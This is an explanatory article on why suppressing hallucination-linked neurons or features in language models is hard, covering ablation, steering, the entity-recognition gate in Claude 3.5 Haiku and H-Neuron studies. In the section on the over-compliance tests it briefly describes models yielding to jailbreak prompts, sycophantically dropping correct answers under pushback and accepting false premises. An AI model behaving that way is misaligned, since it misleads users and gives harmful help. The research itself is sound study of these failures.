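# Why suppressing a hallucination circuit in a deployed language model is hard: side effects, generalisation and the limits of targeted editing

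## Hallucination, circuits and the ways to suppress one

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce fluent, plausible statements that are false or unsupported, which researchers call hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that hallucinations persist partly because training and testing reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

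One simple proposal for reducing hallucination is to record a model's internal activity while it answers questions, find the units that are more active when the answer is invented, and switch them off. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found small sets of such units in six models, fewer than one in a thousand, whose activity predicts a hallucinated answer. *Why AI Models Hallucinate and How to Fix Them*, from the Montreal institute Mila, reports that suppressing "culprit" concepts in a model's middle layers reduced invented content, and presents the method as ready for deployment. Gao and colleagues were more cautious, concluding that simply turning their units up or down does not give effective control, and that the hard part is to cut hallucination while keeping the model helpful.

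### Three kinds of hallucination

"Hallucination" covers several kinds of failure, and a repair for one may not fix the others. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. This is a failure of recall, in which a correct answer exists but the model gives a different one.

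In other cases there is no fact to recall. Gao and colleagues asked models who manufactures "volor pri octacap", a medicine the researchers had made up, so any confident answer was an invention. Sometimes the falsehood comes from the user. A question may presuppose that cats have feathers, or a passage in the prompt may contain a wrong claim about Marie Curie, and the model answers as if it were true. Gao and colleagues class accepting a false premise or false context as over-compliance, meaning giving users what they seem to want at the expense of truth or safety.

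The right behaviour differs from case to case. For the birthday, the model should give the correct date or, failing that, abstain, which means declining to answer or saying that it does not know. For the medicine, the only right response is to abstain, and for the feathered cat the model should correct the question. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that separates some of these cases. One task consists of short questions drawn from Wikipedia, which most models have seen in training, and an ideal model answers them all. Another covers things that do not exist, and an ideal model refuses to answer. An intervention that only makes a model more reluctant to answer would do very well on the second task but give fewer correct answers on the first.

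Researchers also disagree about what to check a statement against. Bang and colleagues check it against the model's training data and input text. If a model's training data end in September 2023 and it names Tokyo as host of the latest Summer Olympics, its answer is out of date but is not a hallucination under their definition. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of definition shapes what a benchmark measures.

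When the context is false, the same answer can count as a hallucination under one definition and as correct under another. Bang and colleagues give the example of a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. If the user asks where the games took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is a hallucination because it contradicts the source. Gao and colleagues used a test in which the model reads a fabricated passage and answers questions about it, and they counted agreement with the passage as the failure. A change that made a model defer less to its context would therefore reduce hallucination by Gao and colleagues' measure and increase it by Bang and colleagues' definition, so a claimed reduction means little unless it is clear how hallucination was measured.

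### The parts inside the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for finding and changing a model's internal parts, describes it as the channel that connects all the components. In each layer, attention blocks add information from other tokens, and feed-forward blocks add the result of processing each token's vector on its own. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, and repeats the process.

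Because the stream is a sum, one can ask what any single part put into it. A neuron is one hidden unit in a feed-forward layer. For each token it computes a number, its activation *a*, and adds *a* times a fixed vector *v* to the residual stream. The whole block's output is therefore

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

where *n* is the number of neurons in the layer. The input determines how hard a neuron pushes, while the line along which it pushes stays the same. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, accordingly treat a neuron as a push that the context turns on.

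*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) searched Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, for H-Neurons. Gao and colleagues gave this name to neurons that a sparse classifier selects as predictors of hallucinated answers. On a set of trivia questions, the search found nine among the model's 348,160 neurons (34 layers of 10,240).

Switching off the nine neurons may have side effects, because some of them probably do more than one job. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), the companion piece by Shone and Dunlap, describes one such neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. It adds "John" both when the prompt concerns the password cracker John the Ripper and when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel. Zeroing the neuron would weaken both answers.

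Meaningful properties often don't correspond to single neurons. A feature is a meaningful property that the model represents internally, and researchers usually look for it as a direction in activation space. The further the activation vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the property is present. A model can represent more features than it has neurons by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, so that one neuron takes part in several features. To separate the features, researchers train an auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the activations as a much longer list of numbers, mostly zeros.

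A circuit is a set of connected features or neurons that together carry out one identifiable computation. To show that a set is a circuit, researchers must block everything outside it and find that the behaviour survives. Zhang and colleagues reproduce a circuit in GPT-2 Medium, an early model from OpenAI, that completes a sentence about the official language of France. It runs through attention heads and feed-forward blocks in many layers. A list of H-Neurons does not meet this standard, because it identifies units whose activity correlates with a bad outcome but does not show what drives them or which later parts of the model use their output. "Hallucination circuit" is therefore a loose name for what most of the suppression experiments have switched off.

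The usual tool for finding such units is a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations. Researchers collect answers, label them true or false, and train the probe to tell the two apart. They commonly report its quality as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds, and *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark covering sixteen detection methods, uses it as the primary metric. The nine neurons in Gemma gave 0.811 on trivia, which means the correct answer scored higher than the hallucinated one in roughly one pair out of five. With other neuron sets, chosen separately for each type of question, Cavus and colleagues got 0.974 on biomedical questions but only 0.628 on questions people had typed into a search engine.

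A high AUROC shows that information about the coming error can be read from the activations. It doesn't show whether the model uses that information, so we would have to change those activations to learn whether the answer changes too.

### Ways to intervene

The table lists the main interventions from the most easily reversed to the most lasting.

| Intervention | What changes | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
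| Activation scaling | A unit's activation, which the operator multiplies by a factor alpha | While the model runs, for as long as the operator applies it |
| Zero or mean ablation | A unit's activation, which the operator sets to zero or to its average | While the model runs |
| Steering | The residual stream or another activation, to which the operator adds a chosen direction | While the model runs, at chosen layers and tokens |
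| Weight editing | A few stored weights | Whenever anyone runs the edited model |
| Further training | Possibly all the weights, adjusted over many examples | Whenever anyone runs the retrained model |

Activation scaling makes a neuron add αav to the stream instead of av, a shift of (α − 1)av. Gao and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 3. Amplifying H-Neurons is useful as an experiment, though not in a deployed model. If turning a neuron up produces more of a behaviour and turning it down produces less, the neuron probably helps to cause it. Because switching off any group of neurons may disturb a model, *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), a study of invented references, includes a control that suppresses an equal number of randomly chosen neurons, repeated five times.

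Zero ablation scales a neuron's activation with alpha at 0, which sets it to zero. If the activation is normally never near zero, the later layers receive a vector unlike any that occurred in training. Mean ablation reduces this problem by holding the activation at its average, which keeps the neuron's typical contribution and removes only its response to the input.

Steering shifts a model's activations along a chosen direction. The usual method for finding that direction averages the activations over two contrasting sets of examples, such as hallucinated and correct answers, and subtracts one average from the other. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) added such a vector at one layer, just before the first token of the answer, at six strengths in both directions. None of the hallucinated answers became correct in any of their seven models. This was a narrow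 intervention, and a broader one might do better, but the result shows that detecting hallucinations can be much easier than correcting them. The side effects of steering also differ from those of scaling, because scaling leaves an inactive neuron unchanged, whereas a steering vector shifts the activations by the same amount whether or not the property was already present.

Weight editing changes a few stored numbers to alter a specific fact or behaviour, typically through a one-off calculation. Further training adjusts the weights gradually. Zhang and colleagues write the goal of a targeted update as the sum of two terms,

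target loss + λ × preservation loss

where the first measures how far the model still is from the desired change, the second how far it has drifted from its old behaviour, and λ sets how much the drift counts. Unlearning, further training meant to remove specified knowledge while keeping the rest, often has this shape. The weakness is in the second term, which registers drift only on the examples somebody thought to include.

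Temporary and permanent interventions differ partly in how they are implemented. Multiplying a neuron's activation by alpha on every run has exactly the same effect as multiplying its output vector by alpha once and saving the changed weights, so ablating a neuron on every run is in practice a weight edit.

All of these changes are static in their basic form, meaning they apply to every input, including the many that the model would have answered correctly. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which studies models that describe images, presents a method that scales down the selected components each time the network runs. By the formula above, scaling a neuron causes a larger shift when its activation is larger, so the inputs at risk are those on which the neuron is active and the answer would have been correct. Cavus and colleagues saw a small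 loss of this sort. Zeroing the nine neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while zeroing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. Because they scored explicit refusals as wrong, the figure does not show how much of the loss came from new false answers and how much from new refusals.

An operator could instead intervene only when a probe flags a likely hallucination, but would then miss some hallucinations and intervene on some correct answers. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a probe flags 70% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones, which is about what an AUROC of 0.8 allows. The probe will flag 70 hallucinations and 225 correct answers.

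### Four tests of a clean repair

A clean repair would reduce hallucination, do so on new kinds of question, leave other behaviour alone, and last.

The first test is whether suppression reduces hallucination at all, since units that predict an error may have little effect on it. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports that zeroing such neurons in three models raised the hallucination rate by 0.19 percentage points, a change well within chance. Testing for a reduction also requires counting correct answers, false answers and abstentions separately, because false answers can fall when the model recalls more or when it abstains more often.

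The second test needs questions that differ in both subject and kind from those used to choose the units. Success on trivia is evidence about failed recall, but much weaker evidence about made-up medicines or feathered cats.

Specificity means leaving other behaviour alone, and any unwanted change outside the target is collateral damage. This test has to be run together with the first two, on the same model at the same setting of alpha, because each is too easy to pass separately. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. Such a model would pass the first two tests on every question, and an unmodified model would pass the third.

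Scaling and steering last only as long as the serving software applies them. Changes to the weights stay in the model file, but the behaviour may still return after more training or under an unfamiliar prompt, and a good score right after the change doesn't guarantee that the underlying computation is gone. Shone and Dunlap examined models that others had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the methods they tested appear to have hidden the knowledge without removing it.

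## How a model decides whether to answer

The effect of switching off part of a model depends on what that part normally does. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced part of the mechanism behind one kind of hallucination, in which a model gives an invented answer about a person or thing it has little information about. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They found that by default the model declines to answer in a conversation, and that it answers when something overrides this default.

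### Declining by default

The default comes from fine-tuning, the training that turns a predictor of text into an assistant. When the researchers gave Haiku only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with pickleball. The model has no information about a Michael Batkin, but such a sentence usually ends with a sport, so a guess is a reasonable continuation. When they put the same question to it as a user, the model apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

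To find out what produced the apology, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward blocks, with 30 million features in place of the neurons. They used it to draw attribution graphs, which show, for one prompt, which active features increased or decreased other features and the output. They then changed some of those features in the original model to test whether the output changed as expected from the graph.

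For the question about Batkin, the graph shows three things happening:

1. Features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and the assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features, which push the output towards an apology.
2. The parts of the name, together with a general feature for first names, activate "unknown name" features, which push the "can't answer" features higher still.
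3. Features related to sport push towards naming a sport, but more weakly, so the apology wins.

Michael Jordan's name activates features specific to him. These activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball". One route to that reply runs from Jordan to basketball, and the other from the word "sport" to sports in general. The second route would favour some sport whoever the question was about, which may be why the model produces a plausible guess when nothing stops it from answering.

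The model can make an error when it recognises a name but cannot recall the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan question were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and none of the "known answer" features were active for Batson. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, calls the Karpathy type of error a "misfire" of the known-answer circuit.

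The table shows what happened when the researchers changed the features.

| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | "Known answer" and "known entity" features raised | The model names a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess |
| Batson's paper | "Known answer" features raised | The model hallucinates, and more strongly as the features rise |
| Karpathy's paper | "Known answer" and "known entity" features lowered substantially | The model eventually declines |
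| Jordan's sport | "Known answer" features lowered | The model sometimes replies with a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | "Unknown name" features raised | The model does not decline |

Of these results, the Karpathy one comes closest to a repair, because lowering a few features turned an invented answer into an abstention. But lowering the "known answer" features also disturbed the correct answer about Jordan. The last row doesn't fit the circuit as described, since raising the "unknown name" features should have produced a refusal. Lindsey and colleagues had to push the features far beyond their original activations to get interesting effects, and they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

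### What the graphs leave out

The evidence for this circuit comes mainly from asking one model those four questions. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the examples they publish are successes. According to Anthropic's summary, understanding the circuits takes a few hours of human effort even for a prompt of a few dozen words. This evidence doesn't show how many of Haiku's hallucinations come from this circuit misfiring.

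The graphs are also incomplete. The substitute model reproduces the original's activations imperfectly, and the graph represents the difference as "error nodes" that have no interpretation. The graph also shows only active features, but the "can't answer" features that matter in the Jordan question are inactive. The researchers therefore had to find those features in the Batkin question first, then look for what suppressed them in the Jordan question.

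The graphs also take the original model's attention patterns as given, so they can show information arriving from the token "Jordan" but not why the model attended to that token. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later extended the method to explain attention patterns through interactions between features. Attention matters here because, in the open models described next, recognising a name appears to change how strongly the model attends to it.

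### Known and unknown entities in open models

Before the work on Haiku, *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar distinction in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights are public. The researchers tested whether each model could recall facts, such as a film's director, about roughly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the cases in between, which would include most half-known entities, such as Karpathy's publications.

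To look for a matching signal inside the models they used sparse autoencoders. From its list of mostly zero numbers a₁, a₂ and so on, a sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activation vector *x* as

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

where each *d* is a fixed direction and *b* is a constant. Training minimises

(squared error of the reconstruction) + λ × (number of non-zero a's)

The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate. The second penalises using many directions at once, which makes each direction more likely to represent something recognisable. Steering with a feature means adding its direction *d* at a strength α.

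Ferrando and colleagues measured the difference between how often each feature was active on the last token of known names and of unknown names. They kept the features for which this difference was large across all four types of entity. In Gemma 2 2B, the best unknown-entity feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and on the film "20 Angry Men", while the best known-entity feature was active on the correct name and title. They also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity feature was active on 53% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B and 76% in Llama, compared with 6% and 13% for the known-entity feature.

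Researchers steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown entities, using directions in its activations that represent whether it recognises an entity. Adding the unknown-entity direction made the model decline almost every time. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals slightly, and in one case made the model invent facts about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, whom it had declined to discuss without steering. The most direct test of suppression removed the unknown-entity direction from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream, and the model then declined far less often on questions it couldn't answer. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and in Llama, and in Llama the known-entity direction did not reduce refusals at all.

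The steering was also strong, at about twice the length of the residual stream vector, and it worked only at the right strength. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B gave Berlin as the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to the model. At a steering strength of α = 200, it declined to answer. At 500, which is within the range the researchers used, it described him as a professional soccer player, and at 1,100 it connected a misspelled version of his name with baseball.

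Steering a model towards abstention may also make it worse at recalling facts, which a count of refusals would not show. Some attention heads in the Gemma 2 models extract facts from the tokens of a name, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. In Gemma 2 2B, adding the unknown-entity direction reduced that attention even when the entity was known. In Gemma 2 9B, however, the top unknown-entity feature lowered attention significantly more than a random feature in only one of ten comparisons.

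### Later tests of the entity features

Later studies mostly confirm that the features track familiarity, but they weaken the claim that these features control abstention. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the steering on Gemma 2 2B with 400 questions about unknown entities and saw abstention rise from 33% to 79%. When they instead set the unknown-entity feature, at the last token of the name, to a high value that still occurs on ordinary inputs, abstention rose by 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Raising the feature at that token to the value reached in the published steering increased abstention by 12 points. They checked the method on a direction for refusing instructions, where a value from the normal range raised refusals by 29 points.

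Another test used two names for the same thing. Gemma answers more accurately about the game *Battlefield Play4Free* than about "BFP4F", and across 500 such pairs, accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the whole residual stream vector from the common name to the rare one recovered nearly all of the gain, but copying only the value of the known-entity feature recovered none of it. The useful information at that token was therefore almost entirely outside this feature.

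A broader direction, the average difference between known and unknown entities, worked better, but its effects differed between the two models Che and Li tested. In Gemma, giving unknown entities the value of known ones along this direction removed 61% of the difference in abstention between the two groups. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same change removed only 7%, although the reverse change, giving known entities the value of unknown ones, reproduced 89% of the difference. This suggests that in Llama the direction is nearly enough to cause abstention, but abstention hardly depends on it at that point in the network.

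Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a similar gap between detection and control with made-up places such as Norlandia. A probe on Gemma 2 2B separated real from invented entities perfectly from layer 5 onwards. But amplifying a feature that responded to unrecognised names, by up to 50 times, produced no extra refusals and two fewer correct answers. Steering along the average difference between the model's activations for invented and real entities made it refuse less. They got better results by taking a different direction that detected invented entities and tilting it 15 degrees towards a refusal direction. The model then refused 73% of questions about obviously invented names and 60% about plausible ones, and wrongly refused 1.8% of real questions. These rates are promising, but the test had only 115 questions, and most of the real ones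 were about well-known facts or genuine places rather than familiar people about whom the model lacked the requested fact.

*Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (Vicentino) reports a replication on Qwen3.6-27B, the largest model in this group. The best single feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814, but steering with it had no effect on refusals. Ablating 200 features at once had a large effect, much larger than ablating 200 random features. On known entities, however, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77% and correct ones fell from 8% to zero. A researcher who measured only the statistical strength of the change, without checking the answers, could have mistaken it for a repair.

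Models also differ in how readily they decline to answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that a Llama model declined 62.9% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, while a Qwen model declined 1.7%. Other chatbots may therefore not share Haiku's strong default towards declining, and a repair that relies on releasing that default would have little to release in a model that almost never declines.

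### A gate for correct and false answers

If the account of Haiku is roughly right, no part of this circuit exists only to produce hallucinations. The "known answer" features that let through the false answer about Karpathy also let through the correct one about Jordan. They work as a gate, and the hallucination occurs because the gate opens when it should stay closed and the rest of the model produces a likely answer as usual.

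An example with hypothetical numbers shows how weakening the familiarity signal can block correct answers along with made-up ones. Suppose familiarity ranges from 0 to 1, the decline signal is 1 minus familiarity, and the model answers when the decline signal is below 0.5. A known person has a familiarity of 0.8, so the decline signal is 0.2 and the model answers correctly. A partly known person has a familiarity of 0.6, so the decline signal is 0.4 and the model makes up an answer. If the familiarity signal is halved, the decline signals become 0.6 and 0.7, and the model declines both questions. It also declines every other question, because halved familiarity can't exceed 0.5, so the decline signal never falls below 0.5.

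A gentler change is to multiply familiarity by 0.7. This gives decline signals of 0.44 for the known person and 0.58 for the half-known one, so the model answers about the first and declines for the second. But it also raises the signal for an obscure scientist with a familiarity of 0.56 from 0.44 to 0.61, so the model declines even though it has the fact. No other factor solves the problem. Scaling keeps people in the same order of familiarity, so any factor that stops the invention about the half-known person (0.6) also stops the correct answer about the scientist (0.56).

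The later tests suggest that no single feature acts as the gate. But the ordering problem would remain with many features, as long as together they measure how familiar the subject is rather than whether the model has the particular fact. For example, the model lacked the title of one of Karpathy's papers, even though he is well known. If a search for H-Neurons picked out part of such a gate, suppressing those neurons would shift the decision to answer or decline for every question that passes through it, and the model would lose some correct answers.

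The circuit also covers only some hallucinations. A question about a cat's feathers has a false premise, but cats are familiar, so a gate based on familiarity would not stop the model from answering. The "can't answer" features in Haiku are active both when the assistant questions a premise and when it lacks information, but Lindsey and colleagues did not trace what would activate them for a false premise about a familiar subject.

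A more selective gate would need a signal about the answer itself. Ferrando and colleagues looked for one using only questions that an earlier Gemma chat model had tried to answer. They found a feature, active on phrases such as "remains under investigation", that separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. The feature adds some information beyond the familiarity of a name, but in about a quarter of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, the wrong one would still score as safer.

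## Neurons that predict hallucination and the effect of scaling them

Lindsey and colleagues started from one mechanism in one model and looked at how it fails, whereas Gao and colleagues started from the failures. Gao and colleagues searched for H-Neurons in six open models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, ranging from 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. They then scaled the neurons' activity up and down and measured how the models' behaviour changed. The search doesn't require a theory of what the neurons do, so other researchers can easily repeat it on a new model.

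### Collecting right and wrong answers

Gao and colleagues took their training questions from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions with short answers. They sampled ten answers to each question at a temperature of 1.0, a setting at which a model's answers vary between attempts. They kept 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly all ten times and 1,000 that it answered wrongly all ten times without saying that it didn't know. OpenAI's GPT-4o then marked only the words that gave the answer, such as "Lisbon" in "The answer is Lisbon".

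Sampling ten times filters out lucky guesses and occasional slips, but the questions a model never gets right probably concern more obscure subjects than those it always gets right. A neuron could therefore distinguish the two groups by responding to unfamiliar names, like some of the features that Ferrando and colleagues found, without helping to produce the false answers. The procedure also leaves out every question that the model answers correctly between one and nine times out of ten, and the errors on these questions may be the easiest to correct with a small change.

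### Measuring a neuron's contribution

A neuron's effect on the residual stream depends on its activation and on the length of the vector it writes, so a high activation may matter little if the vector is short. Gao and colleagues combined the two in a ratio called CETT. For neuron *j* at a given token, it is

CETTⱼ = ‖aⱼvⱼ‖ / ‖a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ‖

where the double bars mean the length of a vector. The numerator is the length of what the neuron adds to the stream, and the denominator is the length of what its whole feed-forward block adds. The researchers averaged this ratio over the answer tokens of each response, and separately over the remaining tokens.

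CETT stands for "cumulative errors of tail truncation" and comes from research on reducing the computation needed to run models. In *ReLU² Wins*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) used it to estimate how much of a block's output would be lost by skipping the whole group of neurons with the smallest outputs. In LLaMA-2 7B, an older Meta model, skipping about 70% of the neurons gave a CETT of only 0.2 and lowered benchmark performance by about 1%. Most neurons therefore contribute little at any given token, which makes it reasonable to look for a few that matter. Gao and colleagues used the same ratio for one neuron at a time.

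They describe this ratio as the fraction of the information flow that comes from the neuron, but it can exceed 1 because contributions can cancel. If one neuron adds 3 units in some direction and another subtracts 2, the output has length 1 and the two ratios are 3 and 2. Taking lengths also discards the sign of the activation, so a neuron gets the same score whether it pushes towards an answer or equally hard away from it.

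The choice of measure seems to have little effect on detection but a large effect on which neurons rank highest. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, trained probes on four open models answering medical questions, using either CETT or raw activation values. The AUROCs were within 0.003 of each other almost everywhere. But when the researchers ranked the neurons in a layer by how well each one separated hallucinated from correct answers, the top fifty under the two measures had only one to four neurons in common. Someone who switched off the top fifty would therefore switch off almost entirely different neurons depending on the measure.

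### Why the classifier selects so few neurons

Gao and colleagues fed the CETT scores into a logistic regression. This multiplies each neuron's score by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the answer is a hallucination. With far more neurons than examples, many different sets of weights would fit the data. To get a short list, the researchers added an L1 penalty, so that training minimises

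(misfit to the labels) + λ × (|θ₁| + |θ₂| + … + |θₘ|)

where the θs are the weights of the model's *m* neurons and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

A simplified case with one neuron shows why the L1 penalty makes most weights exactly zero. Suppose the best-fitting weight is *b*, the misfit for a weight θ is (θ − b)²/2, and the penalty is λ|θ| with λ = 1. If *b* is 3, the penalty reduces the weight to 2. If *b* is 0.6, the weight becomes 0, because moving it away from zero adds 1 per unit to the penalty and reduces the misfit by at most 0.6 per unit. The common alternative, an L2 penalty of λθ²/2, would halve the weights to 1.5 and 0.3, keeping both neurons. With an L1 penalty, a neuron is selected only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. When two neurons carry nearly the same information, the classifier may select only one, so a neuron missing from the list can still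 carry the signal.

The positive class contained only answer tokens from hallucinated responses. The negative class combined answer tokens from correct responses with the remaining tokens from both kinds of response, to exclude neurons that are active whenever the model gives an answer or writes ordinary text. (The formula in the paper gives the positive label to correct answers, but the surrounding prose and the instructions published with the code give it to hallucinated ones.) The neurons with positive weights, called H-Neurons, made up between 0.01 and 0.35 per thousand of each model's feed-forward neurons. In a model the size of Gemma 3 4B, that would be about 3 to 122 neurons.

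The same activations can provide a more accurate detector than this list. According to the instructions published with the code, comparing hallucinated answer tokens directly with correct ones gives the highest accuracy, and an L2 penalty typically adds 1 to 3%. Gao and colleagues gave up some accuracy to get a set of neurons small enough to study and change.

### How well the neurons detect hallucination

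The researchers tested the classifiers on new trivia questions, search-engine questions (NQ-Open), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and questions about invented things, such as the made-up medicine. For comparison, they trained classifiers on equal numbers of randomly chosen neurons. This time the model answered each question once, which is closer to ordinary use than giving ten consistent answers.

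The H-Neurons generally predicted hallucination better than the random neurons. According to Cavus and colleagues, the original accuracy gains over a baseline were about 15 percentage points on trivia and biomedical questions and 11 on search-engine questions. The biggest exception was Llama-3.1-8B on questions about invented things, where accuracy was 43.1% with the H-Neurons and 50.6% with the random neurons.

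On a test with equal numbers of good and bad responses, a classifier that scored 43.1% would be flagging good responses about 14 percentage points more often than inventions. A badly placed cut-off between "hallucinated" and "correct" would not easily explain this, because a classifier that put every response on the same side of the cut-off would still score 50%. For this model and this kind of question, the detection result therefore gives no reason to expect that suppressing the H-Neurons would help.

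### What happened when the researchers scaled them

To find out whether the neurons influence behaviour, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by a factor alpha, ranging from 0 to 3, while the models ran. They reported a "compliance rate" for each of four tests.

| Test | What the model receives | What counts as compliance |
|---|---|---|
| False premises (FalseQA) | A question that assumes something untrue | Answering without correcting the assumption |
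| Misleading context (FaithEval) | A fabricated passage and a question about it | Choosing the passage's answer over the model's own knowledge |
| Pushback (Sycophancy) | The challenge "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" after the model has answered | Replacing a correct answer with a wrong one |
| Harmful requests (Jailbreak) | One of 390 forbidden questions inside a prompt designed to get round safety training | Giving harmful information |

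GPT-4o judged the replies to false premises and harmful requests. A program scored the misleading-context test by checking whether the model's choice matched the listed answer. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests, scores FaithEval the opposite way, counting answers that follow the fabricated passage as correct.

Compliance generally rose with alpha, with an average slope of 3.03 for the smaller models and 2.40 for the larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of alpha, which is the natural reading, moving across the experiment's range from 0 to 3 raises compliance by about 9 points in the smaller models and 7 in the larger ones. But a deployed model starts at 1, so two-thirds of that range makes the behaviour worse. Suppression can only lower alpha from 1 to 0, which switches the neurons off completely. On the same straight line, that would lower compliance by about 3 points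 in the smaller models and 2.4 in the larger ones.

Compliance did not always rise steadily with alpha. On the pushback test, compliance in Gemma 3 4B first rose and then fell. Strong amplification may disturb the model so much that it no longer responds to the challenge in the usual way. The pattern could also come from how the rate is calculated, because it counts only answers that were correct before the challenge. Scaling can change which questions the model gets right at first, so the rates at two values of alpha may cover different sets of questions.

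Gao and colleagues justify using alpha as a measure of a neuron's influence with a short derivation. Scaling the activation of neuron *j* changes its CETT to

‖α aⱼvⱼ‖ / ‖h + (α − 1)aⱼvⱼ‖

where *h* is the original output of the whole block. A single neuron usually contributes so little that the denominator hardly changes, so the ratio is close to alpha times its old value. For a neuron with a CETT of 0.01, tripling the activation gives a new value between 0.0294 and 0.0306. The approximation is weaker when many neurons in one layer change together. If fifty such neurons all pushed in the direction of the block's output, they would supply half its length, and tripling them would double the output. Each neuron's CETT would then be 0.015 instead of 0.03. And even where the approximation holds, it concerns only the size of the neuron's contribution, since the later layers may not respond in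 proportion.

Gao and colleagues describe no random-neuron control for the scaling experiment, although they used one for detection. Compliance generally rises with alpha, which is still some evidence of a specific effect, but without the control it is hard to judge how much of a 3-point change is specific to these neurons.

### The over-compliance interpretation

The four tests have little in common except that the model can go along with a false premise, a fabricated passage, a doubtful user or a harmful request. Because scaling one small set of neurons, the H-Neurons, affected all four tests, Gao and colleagues concluded that these neurons encode a general tendency to comply, even at the expense of truth or safety. On this view, a model that hallucinates an answer to a trivia question is also over-complying, because it supplies the requested name instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

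This account fits the argument by Kalai and colleagues that training and testing reward guessing. It is also compatible with the gate in Haiku, since neurons that favour answering could work against a default of declining. But the way the researchers selected the neurons gives the account little direct support. Both groups of trivia responses contained only attempts to answer, because one was limited to correct answers and the other excluded refusals. The classifier therefore never compared answering with declining and could not select neurons directly for that difference.

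Gao and colleagues could reply that a model needs a stronger push to answer when it lacks the fact, so neurons that promote compliance would be more active during wrong answers than right ones. This could be tested with questions the model can't answer. If the neurons drive the decision to answer, they should be much less active when the model declines. If they mainly respond to unfamiliar subjects, they should be active whether the model answers or not. The second possibility would explain why the neurons predict wrong answers to trivia, but not why amplifying them makes a model more likely to fulfil a harmful request.

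The over-compliance account, if it is right, explains why the model answers when it should abstain, but not why it fails to recall a fact that it may have learned. Making the model less compliant might replace the wrong date for Kalai's birthday with "I don't know", but it would not supply the right date.

The pushback test also doesn't check whether a model with suppressed H-Neurons still accepts valid corrections, which users would care about too. It only records when a model abandons a correct answer, so a model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score.

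### Evidence that the neurons date from pretraining

If fine-tuning had created the H-Neurons, developers might be able to avoid them by changing how they fine-tune. Gao and colleagues therefore looked for the same neurons in the base models, which have been pretrained on large amounts of text but not fine-tuned.

The researchers applied the classifiers, which they had trained on the assistants, to the base models without retraining. Since base models continue text and don't hold conversations, the researchers added "Answer:" after each question and stopped the output at the end of the line. They measured AUROC because fine-tuning can shift activations as a whole and make the old cut-off unreliable. The classifiers did better than chance for all six models on trivia, search-engine and biomedical questions, and their AUROC on trivia was above 86% for the Mistral models.

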